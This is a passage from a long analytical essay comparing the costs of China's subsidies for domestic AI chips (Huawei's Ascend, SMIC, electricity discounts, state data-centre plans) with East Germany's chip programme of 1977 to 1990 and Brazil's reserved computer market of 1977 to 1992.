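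Local governments help the buyers of chips as well as the makers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half if they use domestic chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*. Data centres with Nvidia chips get no discount. According to the same report, Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice as much electricity as an H20 for the same work, so the full discount makes the two bills equal. If the chip is only 30% less efficient, the full discount makes its bill about 29% lower than the H20's.

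The electricity discounts cost little compared with the chips. If all 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 ran all year, each drawing 1 kilowatt including cooling, their power would cost about 5.3 billion yuan at an ordinary price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A 50% discount for every chip would therefore cost less than $400 million. At the prices that Reuters found in September, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in that total would sell for about $21 billion.

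The Chinese government can ensure that domestic chips have buyers. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported that agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning body, were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and at least 80% of the chips would be domestic.

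The policy research firm Trivium China points out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they launched national guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. Trivium also called the sum "peanuts", since it comes to roughly $60 billion a year, against the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies will invest in 2026 alone. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out private spending in China. In 2025 Alibaba alone announced 380 billion yuan of investment over three years. Even so, the American total is many times larger.

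The 80% rule matters more to Huawei than the headline sum. If half of the $60 billion a year went on chips, the rule would reserve $24 billion a year for Chinese makers, more than the whole 2026 output of Ascend 950s would sell for. The money would come from the phone companies' revenue and borrowing, so their customers and shareholders, of whom the state is the largest shareholder, would pay any extra cost of the domestic chips.

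### Why SMIC makes a profit

SMIC is profitable even though it belongs to an industry that costs more and performs worse. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $3.19 billion, 34% more than a year earlier, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 29.9%, according to ifeng's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Operating profit, which also deducts research and administration costs, doubled to $710 million.

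Most of SMIC's products are not advanced. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6% of wafer revenue, industrial and automotive customers 19.3%, and smartphones only 14.3%. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related chips had beaten expectations. But the chips Zhao named were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage electrical power. Foundries make BCD chips on mature processes, which are older and need no EUV. A data centre needs thousands of such chips around its processors, so the AI boom helps SMIC even where it is not trying to match Nvidia's suppliers. ifeng calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer. That is about $2,300 for a standard 300 mm wafer, and foundries charge several times more at 7 nm.

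Full factories also raise SMIC's margin. A foundry buys its machines up front and spreads their cost over several years as depreciation, a charge that stays the same whether the machines are busy or idle. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity that quarter, up from 93.7% in the second, and its revenue rose by $184 million while its cost of sales fell slightly. When orders fall, the same charge is spread over fewer chips and the margin shrinks. New factories also add depreciation, which the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, in *壹评级：中芯国际三季度业绩超预期，接近满产验证盈利弹性* (2026), gives as one reason why SMIC expects its margin to slip to 26–28% in the fourth quarter.

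Captive demand helps keep the factories full. Customers in China supplied 90.8% of SMIC's revenue, up from 86.2% a year earlier, and Zhao said SMIC had shifted capacity towards them. It is hard to judge how many of these customers are captive. Some buy from SMIC because officials pressure them or because they fear American sanctions, but others may simply need wafers while factories are short of capacity. Zhao expects the shortage to last until at least mid-2028.

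An outsider cannot work out from any of this what it costs to make an Ascend processor. SMIC reports its wafer revenue by use, region and wafer size, but not by process node. Advanced wafers are also a tiny part of its output. If each Ascend 950 contains two dies of 400 mm², and 35% of the dies SMIC makes are usable, then SMIC needs about 43,000 standard wafers for all the Ascend 950s of 2026. That is less than 1% of the silicon it sells in a year. Losing $10,000 on each of those wafers would reduce SMIC's gross profit by only about 11%.

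SMIC could also place the losses elsewhere. In the third quarter it put $1.3 billion into associated companies, more than the $1.1 billion it spent on its own plant and equipment, and its results announcement did not name the recipients. SMIC reports only its own share of an associate's profit or loss, so the associate's costs stay out of its gross margin. Outside shareholders in its part-owned subsidiaries were entitled to $223 million, about a third of the quarter's profit. The market research firm TrendForce, in *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026), interpreted the SMNC purchase as a way to buy profits that would ease the pressure of research spending on earnings. SMNC makes mature chips, so this interpretation is consistent with SMIC using its older factories to pay for newer ones. But it does not prove that the advanced factories lose money, because Huawei may be paying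 SMIC enough to cover their costs. Huawei has no stock-market listing and doesn't publish separate results for Ascend.

### What the subsidy counts leave out

The OECD's MAGIC database, opened to the public in June (OECD, 2026), is the most thorough attempt to measure subsidies firm by firm. It covers 525 of the world's largest industrial firms from 2005 to 2024. Relative to revenue, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support as firms based in OECD countries, depending on the region. In semiconductors, support averaged just over 2% of revenue worldwide, but came close to 10% for Chinese chip firms in 2021 and 2022.

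The OECD also links almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains in global market share to subsidies, compared with 22% for all the firms that grew, and finds no significant gains in productivity or profitability. Beijing rejected the report as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhu He and Guo Kai of the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40) replied in more detail. CF40 is a Chinese think tank whose members come from government, finance and universities.

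Zhu and Guo (2026), in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, mainly dispute how the OECD values cheap loans. The OECD puts support at 2.4% of revenue across all the Chinese firms in its sample, and loans account for 1.6 points of that. Without the loans, they argue, Chinese firms would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere. The OECD starts from China's loan prime rate, which is officially the rate that banks offer their best customers. It adds a premium for each firm's risk, and if the firm pays less than the total, it counts the difference as a subsidy. But in March 2026 Chinese banks priced 48.8% of their loans below the prime rate and only 41.9% above it, so Zhu and Guo conclude that the prime rate is closer to an average. They add that Chinese mortgage rates have also been below the prime rate since 2023, and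 that this isn't considered a subsidy to homebuyers.

The prime rate is not a floor, but the loans may still carry a subsidy. State banks make most corporate loans in China, so a typical rate may be lower than private lenders would charge a risky firm. But a rate that half of all borrowers get is poor evidence that the banks are favouring any particular industry. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for steel and aluminium but much less for chips, because the OECD finds that subsidies from cheap loans are not very large in technology industries, which raise more of their money by selling shares.

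Zhu and Guo's own evidence comes from the annual reports of more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2025. Government subsidies to these firms peaked at 227 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 176 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds went to older industries. SMIC's subsidies fell from nearly 5% of its revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025, and from more than 300% of its net profit to 22%. Subsidies should shrink in this way as an infant industry matures. However, the data exclude Huawei, which is not listed, and cash subsidies do not include income-tax relief, cheap land or the value of having customers who cannot buy from Nvidia.

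The biggest omission in both studies is state equity. Zhu and Guo treat the large sums that newer industries raise by selling shares as a sign that markets finance them, but in the chip industry the buyer is often the Big Fund or a city government. The OECD is working on a way to add such support to its database. *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective*, by the OECD economists Sauvage and Steidl (2022), explains that the state gives a subsidy when it keeps its money in a firm whose returns stay below what private investors would demand. For example, if a state fund puts 10 billion yuan into a factory that earns 2% a year, and private investors would insist on 10%, the subsidy is 800 million yuan a year. The state budget does not record this subsidy, and the factory's accounts show only a small profit. Tracing the owners is also laborious. A simplified chart by Sauvage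 and Steidl, based mostly on 2018 data, puts the finance ministry, the Beijing city government, China Mobile and the state tobacco company behind SMNC.

Estimates of state support are much higher when they include equity. The OECD's 2019 study of 21 chip firms did include it, and TechNode (2019) reported from that study that SMIC received support worth more than 40% of its revenue between 2014 and 2018. Zhu and Guo's figure for SMIC in 2018 is nearly 5%. The two figures cover different periods, and the larger one also includes loans and tax relief, but the eightfold difference shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as support.

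The larger figure also has a weakness. A chip factory earns little in its first years, so its returns over five years will look poor even if the investment later pays off. The SMNC deal suggests that some of what looked like a subsidy in 2018 was long-term investment.

### What the country can afford

The IMF economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy in China* that grants, tax benefits, and cheap credit and land for favoured industries together cost China about 4% of GDP a year. They took the amounts from listed companies' financial reports and the land registry, then used an economic model to estimate how the policies shift labour and capital between firms. Subsidies tend to cause overproduction in favoured industries, while trade and regulatory barriers hold output down. Overall, they estimate that these policies lower China's productivity by about 1.2%.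 Applied to 2025 GDP, a 1.2% loss is about 1.7 trillion yuan a year, nearly as much as the five-year data-centre plan.

*Red Ink*, an older study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reached a much lower total. It estimated that China spent at least 1.73% of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, or more than $248 billion, and described its method as conservative. Both totals cover every industry the government supports, with no separate figure for AI chips.

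Local governments, which pay for much of this support, have less money than they used to. Their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to the finance ministry. The ministry put their hidden debt, owed through companies outside their official budgets, at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. In November 2024 the national legislature let them replace 10 trillion of it with official bonds over several years. This lowers their interest payments but does not reduce the debt. In 2023 the central government also restricted new projects in a dozen heavily indebted regions, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, the three that offer cheap power for domestic chips.

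The central government's own debt was only about a quarter of GDP at the end of 2024, so it could take over more of the cost if the provinces ran short. It could also redirect credit. Zhu and Guo calculate that sixteen state-owned builders, utilities and transport firms took on 47% of all new debt among listed companies in 2025. In the same year, the older, asset-heavy industries added 897 billion yuan of debt while their profits fell by 149 billion. Electronics, computing, machinery, electrical equipment and pharmaceuticals together took only 22% of the new debt over eight years. If Beijing had to choose, it could free up far more money than chips need by lending less to roads and power plants.

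AI chips currently cost China very little, even counting what buyers pay. The $21 billion of Ascend 950s would do as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which cost roughly $6 billion at Epoch AI's price. The extra $14 billion or so is 0.07% of GDP. The extra cost is nearer $8 billion if the chips are compared on memory bandwidth. Some of it is not a loss to China, because it becomes profit for Huawei and its Chinese suppliers during a shortage.

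The cost is small because the output is small. Nvidia's 2026 production has more than 40 times the computing power of those Ascend 950s. At the same extra cost per unit of computing power, matching it would cost China over $600 billion a year, or about 3% of GDP. That is three-quarters of the IMF economists' total for all of China's industrial policy. Prices would probably fall well before Huawei reached that scale, as memory became less scarce and SMIC's yields improved. But even a third of that sum would be 1% of GDP a year, too much for officials to leave spread among banks, phone companies and provincial electricity bills.

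## East Germany's chip programme, 1977 to 1990

Of all the older subsidised industries, East Germany's chip industry most resembles China's. State support began with a party decision in 1977 and lasted until the state disappeared in 1990. In the late 1980s the country spent a little over 1% of its national income each year on supporting the industry. It had 16 million people, and a Western embargo kept it from buying the best chips and the machines that make them.

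### The decision to build chips

Machine tools were one of East Germany's safest exports until the mid-1970s, when Japanese firms began to sell tools with small built-in computers. These tools cut metal more precisely, and customers soon insisted on them, so East German toolmakers needed microprocessors. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021), the Central Committee of the ruling party, the SED, learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind the world leaders in microelectronics. That June the committee voted to speed up chip development and production.

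Party leaders knew that the country couldn't build a chip industry alone. They meant to share the work with other members of Comecon, the Soviet-led trade bloc, and to buy licences from Western firms. But from the mid-1970s CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries, tightened its rules on high technology. The only useful partner inside the bloc was the Soviet Union, whose military kept its chip work secret even from East German firms that made weapons electronics for it. By the 1980s East Germany was trying to make nearly everything itself.

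Planners grouped the state factories into combines, each under a single management. The Erfurt combine, formed in 1978, made processors and most of the country's other chips. A research centre in Dresden developed the most advanced memory, and the Robotron combine, also in Dresden, built computers. Carl Zeiss Jena, an old optics firm, made the machines that print circuits onto wafers. A plant at Frankfurt (Oder), little known abroad, made 110 million chips in 1989, about 70% of national output. Most were far simpler than the memory chips that made the news.

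### Copies and smuggled machines

East German engineers took many of their designs from the West. They stripped bought or stolen chips layer by layer, photographed the circuits and redrew them for their own factories. In 1980 a factory in Erfurt began making a copy of the American Z80 processor, four years after the original. Its copy of Intel's 80286 arrived in 1989, seven years after the original. Copying saves design work, but it can't begin until the original exists, and engineers can't learn from a finished chip the temperatures, gases and timings that produce a good yield.

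The state relied heavily on smuggling for equipment. The main buyers were Commercial Coordination, a secretive office in the foreign trade ministry under Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, and the Stasi, the secret police, whose foreign intelligence service had a section for science and technology. They usually got the blueprints and samples they wanted, but paid more than the market price. Smugglers couldn't install machines, repair them or promise spare parts. This was a bigger handicap with factory equipment than it is with today's smuggled memory, which needs no servicing. West Germany's Siemens had also fallen behind, and it caught up by buying licences, which came with technical help.

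The Stasi's involvement also harmed the industry itself. Buthmann (1997) makes the secret police central to his study of the chip programme's failure at Carl Zeiss Jena. Werner Hartmann had founded the Dresden research centre in 1961. After the Stasi investigated him, he lost his post in 1974, three years before the party decided it urgently needed chips.

### A shorter lag at a higher price

In 1986 the government commissioned a one-megabit memory chip from Dresden and Jena. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received the first sample on 12 September 1988 before a crowd of journalists. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, employees had swapped the real chip for a similar one shortly beforehand, and one of them still has the original. Honecker wanted to show the chip to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Marotz notes that Western firms were already developing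 the four-megabit chip, although according to Jungle World the West's lead appeared to have shrunk to three years.

The dates for the older memory chips come from an appendix to Mittag and Honecker (1988), *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988*, a set of papers that went to the Politburo, the party's top body. Günter Mittag was the party's economics secretary. The table lists these dates beside the approximate years in which the leading firms reached volume production.

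| Memory chip | Leaders' volume production | East German production | Lag | East German cost (East German marks) | Western price (West German marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobit | About 1980 | 1987 | 7 years | 40 | 4.50 |
| 256 kilobit | About 1984 | Planned for 1988 | 4 years | 534 | 5 to 7 |
| 1 megabit | About 1986 | Samples in 1988, about 50,000 chips by 1990 | 2 years to a sample | Unknown | Unknown |

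The programme was catching up when measured by the first chips it produced, but East Germany was not catching up in other electronics. By 1989 it was about four years behind in components, seven in computers and thirteen in telephone equipment. East German slides catalogued by museum-digital compare when each memory generation arrived in East Germany and abroad, and show no catching up despite enormous effort.

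The figure of 534 marks for a single chip is often credited to *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989), a secret report that the planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, and four colleagues wrote for the Politburo in October 1989. The report gives no price for any single chip, but it puts the cost of East German microelectronics at several times the international level and the support the industry needed at more than 3 billion marks a year.

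The 256-kilobit chip cost 534 East German marks, against a world price of 5 to 7 West German marks. Because the East German mark was worth less, the real gap was much smaller than a hundredfold. In November 1989 a speaker told the Central Committee that East Germany needed 8 to 12 of its own marks to earn one dollar, or roughly 4 to 6 for each West German mark. At that rate the chip cost about 13 to 27 times the world price, and another estimate puts it at 15 times. The 64-kilobit chip cost only about twice the world price. Some of the difference arose because any new chip is expensive at first. Still, from the 64-kilobit chip to the 256-kilobit chip, East Germany's lag fell from seven years to four while its cost relative to the world price rose about tenfold.

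### Why costs stayed high

East German chips were expensive mainly because the country made so few of them. It produced about half a million 256-kilobit chips per factory, while a plant needed to make around 120 million to be economic, a 240-fold difference, or nearly eight doublings of output. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling, as Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, low volume alone would make the East German chip about six times as expensive. Low yields are part of this effect, because engineers with few wafers have few chances to find out what goes wrong.

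The remaining gap, a factor of two to four, probably came from doing too many things at once. East Germany met between 50% and 83% of its own chip needs, depending on the estimate, against 20–30% for West Germany, which bought the rest from the best producers. East Germany also built much of its own production equipment. Schürer and colleagues blamed a policy under which each combine was supposed to make everything itself.

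Domestic production didn't always save foreign currency. In 1988 officials proposed making video recorders in East Germany. Each would have needed 800 valuta marks' worth of imported parts in 1990, when an imported recorder cost 450 to 500. The valuta mark was the planners' unit for Western trade and equalled one West German mark. Even Mittag, who defended the chip programme, called the proposal uneconomic.

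Soviet partners gave the programme little help. In 1987 they promised components worth 607 million marks and delivered 363 million marks' worth, about 60%. Making one-megabit chips required 84 types of machine, of which East Germany took on 29, the Soviet Union 33 and other Comecon countries 7. Mittag names no supplier for the other 15.

### Who paid

Schürer's office expected to invest 15 billion marks in microelectronics from 1986 to 1990, including 2.5 to 3 billion valuta marks, and another 10 billion in computers and computer-aided design. Total industrial investment was about 43 billion marks in 1988, based on energy investment of 12.1 billion, which was 28.1% of the total. The planned spending on microelectronics averaged 3 billion marks a year, or about 7% of the 1988 total. Including computers and computer-aided design raises the share to about 12%.

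The yearly support of 3 billion marks came on top of the investment in chips. Schürer and colleagues equated 30 billion marks with three years of planned growth, which implies a national income of 250 to 280 billion marks. Support and chip investment together were a little over 2% of that, though the two may overlap. East Germany's measure of national income left out most services, so the share of GDP would be somewhat lower. That share is still close to the 1.73% of GDP that the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated for all of China's industrial policy in 2019.

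Other communist countries paid part of the programme's cost. Mittag calculated that East Germany's electrical and electronic exports to them earned 133 marks for every 100 marks the goods were worth at domestic prices, a gain of 2.8 billion marks in 1988. Chips from the Erfurt combine sold there for twice their domestic price, and Robotron's computers for more than four times theirs. Schürer attributed this to higher prices inside the bloc than on the world market. East Germany could sell the same goods in the West only with large subsidies.

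Robotron's computers were part of a larger copying programme. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union set aside its own designs and chose to copy IBM's System/360. With East Germany and other partners, it built a family of machines, known in German as ESER, that could run programs written for IBM's. This spared them years of writing software, and Huawei now supports the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA for a similar reason. But IBM brought out System/370 before the first copies went into use, and the bloc spent the next two decades following IBM from one generation to the next. East Germany delivered its 1,000th computer to the Soviet Union in 1986. The buyers had few alternatives, so a good profit on these sales did not show that the machines were good.

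### The argument over stopping

In April 1988 Schürer sent Honecker a private paper proposing that East Germany build no more chip plants for the time being. He wanted to keep modernising the existing ones and cut costs by specialising, especially with the Soviet Union. The money saved would go to makers of processing machinery, such as textile and printing machines. These firms sold well abroad but could barely replace their own worn-out equipment. The party had launched the chip programme in 1977 to protect machinery exports, but according to Schürer it was now taking investment that the machinery makers needed.

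In a reply that Honecker circulated to the whole Politburo, Mittag called the proposal incomprehensible and wrong. He argued that every modern industrial state was concentrating investment on microelectronics. East Germany had spent 481 million valuta marks on Western components in six years, and the Soviet Union wasn't delivering what it had promised, so he thought East Germany needed more capacity of its own. He also wanted it to become the sole supplier of some goods to its allies, so they would depend on it.

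A country that can't rely on its suppliers has a case for making its own parts. But Mittag used every shortage as a reason to build, and he never said what cost would be too high. Honecker sided with him, and that settled the matter, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the secret police's files. The Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, knew how bad the economy was, but this didn't shake Honecker's trust in Mittag.

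### Debt, or the fall of the state

Honecker fell from power in October 1989, and his successor, Egon Krenz, asked for an honest account of the economy. Schürer and colleagues reported that debt to the West had grown from 2 billion valuta marks in 1970 to 49 billion. They warned that just stopping its growth in 1990 would cut living standards by 25–30% and make the country ungovernable. Later calculations subtracted the secret reserves held by Schalck-Golodkowski's office and put the net debt at less than half the reported 49 billion, but the Politburo did not know this at the time.

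Chips caused only a small part of this debt, which had risen by about 23 billion valuta marks since 1985. The chip programme's planned Western purchases for 1986 to 1990 came to 3 billion at most, about an eighth of the rise even if the state had borrowed all of it. Interest and other borrowing costs came to about 13 billion in three years, and falling prices for oil products wiped out most of the export surplus that was supposed to pay them.

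The planners who wrote the report did not propose closing the industry either. Ten days before the Berlin Wall opened, they listed microelectronics among the country's achievements and asked for closer cooperation with the Soviet Union on the most advanced circuits.

The programme ended because the East German state ended. The Erfurt combine dissolved at the end of June 1990, days before East Germany adopted the West German mark. Factories then had to pay wages in West German marks at a rate of one for one, although exporters had needed to spend 4 to 6 East German marks to earn one West German mark. Their Comecon customers would also have had to pay in hard currency, and could now buy better products elsewhere.

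If East Germany had survived, it would probably have kept its existing plants and given up on the next generation of chips. Its planned Western earnings in 1989 covered only 35% of what it owed and wanted to buy, so it could hardly have found another 3 billion valuta marks for equipment.

Some of the skills outlasted the country. The Dresden research centre became a company that survived until an American firm bought it in 2015. Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD built factories in the city in the 1990s, and about 40,000 people now work in the region's chip industry. But this success needed foreign technology and a second round of subsidies, so it can't be credited to East Germany's subsidies alone.

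### Sixteen million people and 1.4 billion

East Germany's home market was too small for its chip industry, but China's is not. An output of 120 million chips would have meant seven or eight for every East German, but only one for every twelve people in China. SMIC can keep its older factories almost full with domestic orders. China also runs large trade surpluses and holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so it can pay for whatever equipment foreigners are willing to sell. Its suppliers are mostly at home, where Beijing can press them to deliver, while East Berlin could only complain to Moscow. The extra cost of Huawei's best chips is at most about 0.07% of GDP, far less than the burden East Germany carried.

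The resemblance to East Germany is stronger in the most advanced chips. Huawei needs few wafers for its Ascend 950s, and the memory shortage limits how many it can make, however large the market is. China is also trying to duplicate a supply chain that no country, including the United States, has ever had entirely within its borders. Its much larger economy can pay for more duplication than East Germany's could, but money doesn't shorten the time engineers need to get each tool working.

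First samples are a poor guide to progress in either East Germany or China. East Germany showed its one-megabit chip about two years after the leading producers had begun volume production, and never made it in quantity. When the Chinese company CXMT produces small batches of HBM3E, its output and yield a year or two later will be a better measure of its progress than the date of the first batch.

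## Brazil's reserved computer market, 1977 to 1992

Brazil closed its market for small computers to foreign firms in 1977, the same year East Germany's ruling party voted for its chip programme. While East Germany funded its industry largely through state investment, Brazil's government spent little and left the cost to computer buyers, who paid more for older machines. That cost was small as a share of national income, but the buyers included some of Brazil's most powerful companies, and their opposition grew as computers spread into every kind of factory.

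### Keeping foreign firms out

By 1974 computers were Brazil's third-largest manufactured import, after aircraft and tractors, and cost about $100 million a year. Oil prices had just soared, so the government was looking for imports to cut. *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck, 2012) traces the reserved-market policy to engineers in CAPRE, a federal commission that had begun by rationalising the government's own computers. In December 1975 CAPRE gained the power to approve or refuse every import of data-processing equipment.

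In 1976 IBM tried to enter Brazil's minicomputer market before the government closed it to foreign firms. It started making a minicomputer, a mid-sized machine for offices and laboratories, at its plant in São Paulo state. It had collected about 400 expressions of interest when the government ordered it to close the line and export what it had built. The next year CAPRE invited bids to make minicomputers in Brazil. Sixteen companies applied, and CAPRE rejected all seven foreign ones. It chose three Brazilian firms to make them alongside Cobra, a company the state had helped to found. The three firms could license a foreign design once, for at most 3% of sales, and had to develop later models themselves.

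Brazil's ordinary import protection covered any factory in Brazil, but the computer reserve covered only Brazilian-owned firms, so a foreign company could not get round it by building a local plant. IBM could still make mainframes, the largest computers, but on strict terms. For one model, the government set a minimum memory so that IBM couldn't sell a cheap version to compete with local minicomputers, and it required IBM to export three machines for every two it sold in Brazil.

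In 1979 the military government replaced CAPRE with the Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI), which answered to the National Security Council. When a company asked to import a product, SEI asked Brazilian manufacturers whether they could supply it, and refused the request if one claimed it could. SEI also widened the reserve to cover medical and measuring instruments. Congress wrote the policy into law in October 1984, shortly before the return to civilian rule, with only one senator opposed. According to Seward, the law gave the reserve a legal basis for eight years.

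Public money played a minor part. The state development bank supplied most of Cobra's capital until 1977, when eleven private banks bought 39% of the company. The president vetoed parts of the 1984 law, mainly those on government research spending, and Seward reports complaints that the state was slow to deliver promised research money.

### Measuring the lag behind American computers

A personal computer of 1990 was far better than one of 1984, so a comparison of price tags would miss most of the progress. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, dealt with this by estimating how much each feature added to the price. They took about 2,500 prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists that the newspaper Folha de São Paulo printed between October 1984 and July 1992, and fitted an equation of this form:

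ln(price) = a + b₁ ln(memory) + b₂ ln(disk size) + … + age of model + quarter of sale

The equation also included terms for the type of processor, the accessories and the maker. In a 1993 working paper, Luzio and Greenstein report a coefficient of 0.36 for memory, so a machine with twice the memory cost about 28% more (2^0.36 ≈ 1.28). If a maker doubled a model's memory without changing its price, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 22%. The quarter-of-sale terms measure how far prices fell after accounting for better features.

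On this measure, Brazilian computers improved quickly, with dollar prices falling about 17% a year between 1984 and 1990. But the published article concludes that international rivals improved faster and Brazil usually trailed them by three to five years. In 1985, for example, a Brazilian buyer got the value for money that an American buyer had got in mid-1981.

In the working paper, Luzio and Greenstein also compare prices directly. They used a similar equation for American computers to estimate what the average Brazilian machine of 1984 would have cost in the United States, which came to 53% of the Brazilian price. They then carried this ratio forward using the rate at which prices changed in each country. By 1988 the American price was 79% of the Brazilian one, which suggests that Brazil was catching up, but its lag measured in years widened over the same period. Year-to-year movements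 in dollar prices aren't reliable, because Luzio and Greenstein used official exchange rates, which the government froze at times during very high inflation. Still, Brazil never draws level with the United States on either measure.

Beck's figures suggest a much larger price gap than Luzio and Greenstein's. In 1987 a standard PC with a printer cost $5,850 on average in Brazil, more than three times the US average of $1,850. Luzio and Greenstein's ratio for that year implies a gap of only 18%. Beck's figures come from a consultancy's survey of two common configurations and are probably the better guide to what legal buyers paid. Luzio and Greenstein's method covers hundreds of models and is more informative about how fast those models improved.

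Beck also estimates that standard microcomputers reached the Brazilian market after a delay of only one to two years. Local copies could therefore be on sale long before they were good value.

Brazilian machines cost more partly because their makers had to use local parts, which sold for two to five times international prices. Small scale was another handicap. Brazilian firms made about 183,000 microcomputers in 1986, and ten firms shared roughly 80% of sales, an average of about 15,000 machines each. Brazilian firms exported almost none.

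### The cost to buyers

Luzio and Greenstein estimated what buyers lost with a formula that, in simplified form, is:

loss = k × spending × (1 + 0.75k)

Here k is the share of the Brazilian price a buyer would have saved by paying the American price. The term in brackets adds the value of computers people would have bought if they had been cheaper, assuming a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.5%. In 1984 k was 0.466 and legal sales were $127 million, which gives a loss of about $80 million.

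| Year | Legal sales of Brazilian microcomputers ($ million) | Price above the American level | Loss to buyers ($ million) | Loss as share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 127 | 87% | 80 | 0.03% |
| 1985 | 384 | 58% | 179 | 0.07% |
| 1986 | 746 | 43% | 277 | 0.10% |
| 1987 | 644 | 18% | 112 | 0.04% |
| 1988 | 279 | 27% | 68 | 0.02% |

These losses add up to $716 million, or 33% of spending. The published article gives a lower headline figure, approaching 20%, probably because it subtracts what producers gained. A Macmillan trade textbook that draws on the article subtracts a producer gain of $29 million, about half of the extra that buyers paid, from the 1984 loss. Making the same subtraction in every year leaves a net loss of 19% to 20% of spending.

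Even the lower figure probably understates the damage. If legal buyers in 1987 paid three times the American price, as Beck's survey suggests, the formula gives a loss of more than $600 million for that year instead of $112 million. The formula also leaves out the effect on companies that did without a computer or used a worse one.

Small buyers often avoided the policy by buying smuggled PCs, which cost an average of $2,460 in 1987, only a third more than in the United States. Smuggled machines made up about a quarter of the microcomputers in use that year and, by one estimate, 65% of the PC market by 1991. Large companies and public bodies had to buy legally because inspectors could easily raid them, so the policy was most expensive for the customers with the most political influence.

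Smuggling also hurt the firms that the reserve was supposed to help. Seward describes a microcomputer industry that produced almost nothing but IBM copies, which took little technical skill to make. Companies that did serious research lost business to rivals that smuggled parts or copied foreign designs.

### How users turned against the reserve

Protecting an input from foreign competition makes every industry that uses it less productive. Suppose a carmaker exports a car for $10,000 that costs $9,500 to make, including $200 for computers and computer-controlled machinery. If that equipment costs 60% more at home, the car costs $120 more to make. The foreign buyer won't pay extra, so the profit falls by nearly a quarter, from $500 to $380. The carmaker loses more if it buys the equipment years late and builds cars less efficiently in the meantime. China's AI companies face the same problem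 when they have to buy Huawei's chips.

This kind of opposition tends to grow as the protected product becomes more useful. In 1977 few Brazilian companies depended on minicomputers. By the late 1980s machine tools, telephone exchanges and cars all used electronics, so SEI's decisions affected far more firms, even though Brazilian computers had improved. When SEI tried to extend the reserve to car electronics, the carmaker Autolatina objected that there was no competitive local supplier and that Brazil's car exports would suffer, and SEI backed down.

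The 1984 law gave industrial users a formal voice through a seat on the council that supervised SEI. The seat went to FIESP, the federation of São Paulo's industries and the most influential business lobby in the country. In late 1987 FIESP submitted a paper in which it first supported the national policy and then criticised nearly every part of how it was run. It called SEI's control of imports a "great obstacle to the development of Brazilian industry" and asked for freer access to foreign technology and foreign partners. It also argued that technological autonomy need not mean self-sufficiency, which no country could achieve.

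The reserve also had strong defenders, including the military, nationalist politicians and the computer makers. Several of the largest banks had invested in computer firms, which gave them a reason to oppose foreign competition. But by 1987 Colonel Edison Dytz, a former head of SEI and one of the architects of the 1984 law, had become a harsh critic of the policy and of his own earlier defence of it.

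### The American trade case

On 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day, President Reagan announced an investigation of the reserve under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows the president to punish unfair trade practices. Beck argues that Reagan mainly wanted to look tough on trade and head off protectionist laws in Congress. No American company answered the US government's request for written evidence. IBM had a profitable mainframe business in Brazil and feared a backlash.

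Brazil's computer policy exposed its other industries to the threat of US sanctions. SUNS (1986) reported that the United States was threatening to act against Brazilian exports, especially shoes and clothing. In November 1987 the United States announced 100% tariffs on 66 Brazilian products, worth $105 million, after SEI refused to let Microsoft license MS-DOS in Brazil. SEI had refused because a local company, Scopus, had an equivalent, though Scopus later admitted copying parts of it from Microsoft. Brazil responded to the tariffs by passing a law protecting software copyright and admitting a newer version of MS-DOS, and the United States suspended the tariffs in February 1988.

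The case did less to end the reserve than its timing might suggest. American pressure made the policy a matter of national pride and discouraged President Sarney, who privately disliked it, from criticising it in public. One Brazilian computer executive called the US trade representative "the best ally to the market reserve we could have had". But officials at SEI told Beck that the attention made it harder to justify refusing foreign companies. In 1986 and 1987 they approved a joint venture between IBM and a Brazilian steel group, and a $130 million investment by the American chipmaker Texas Instruments.

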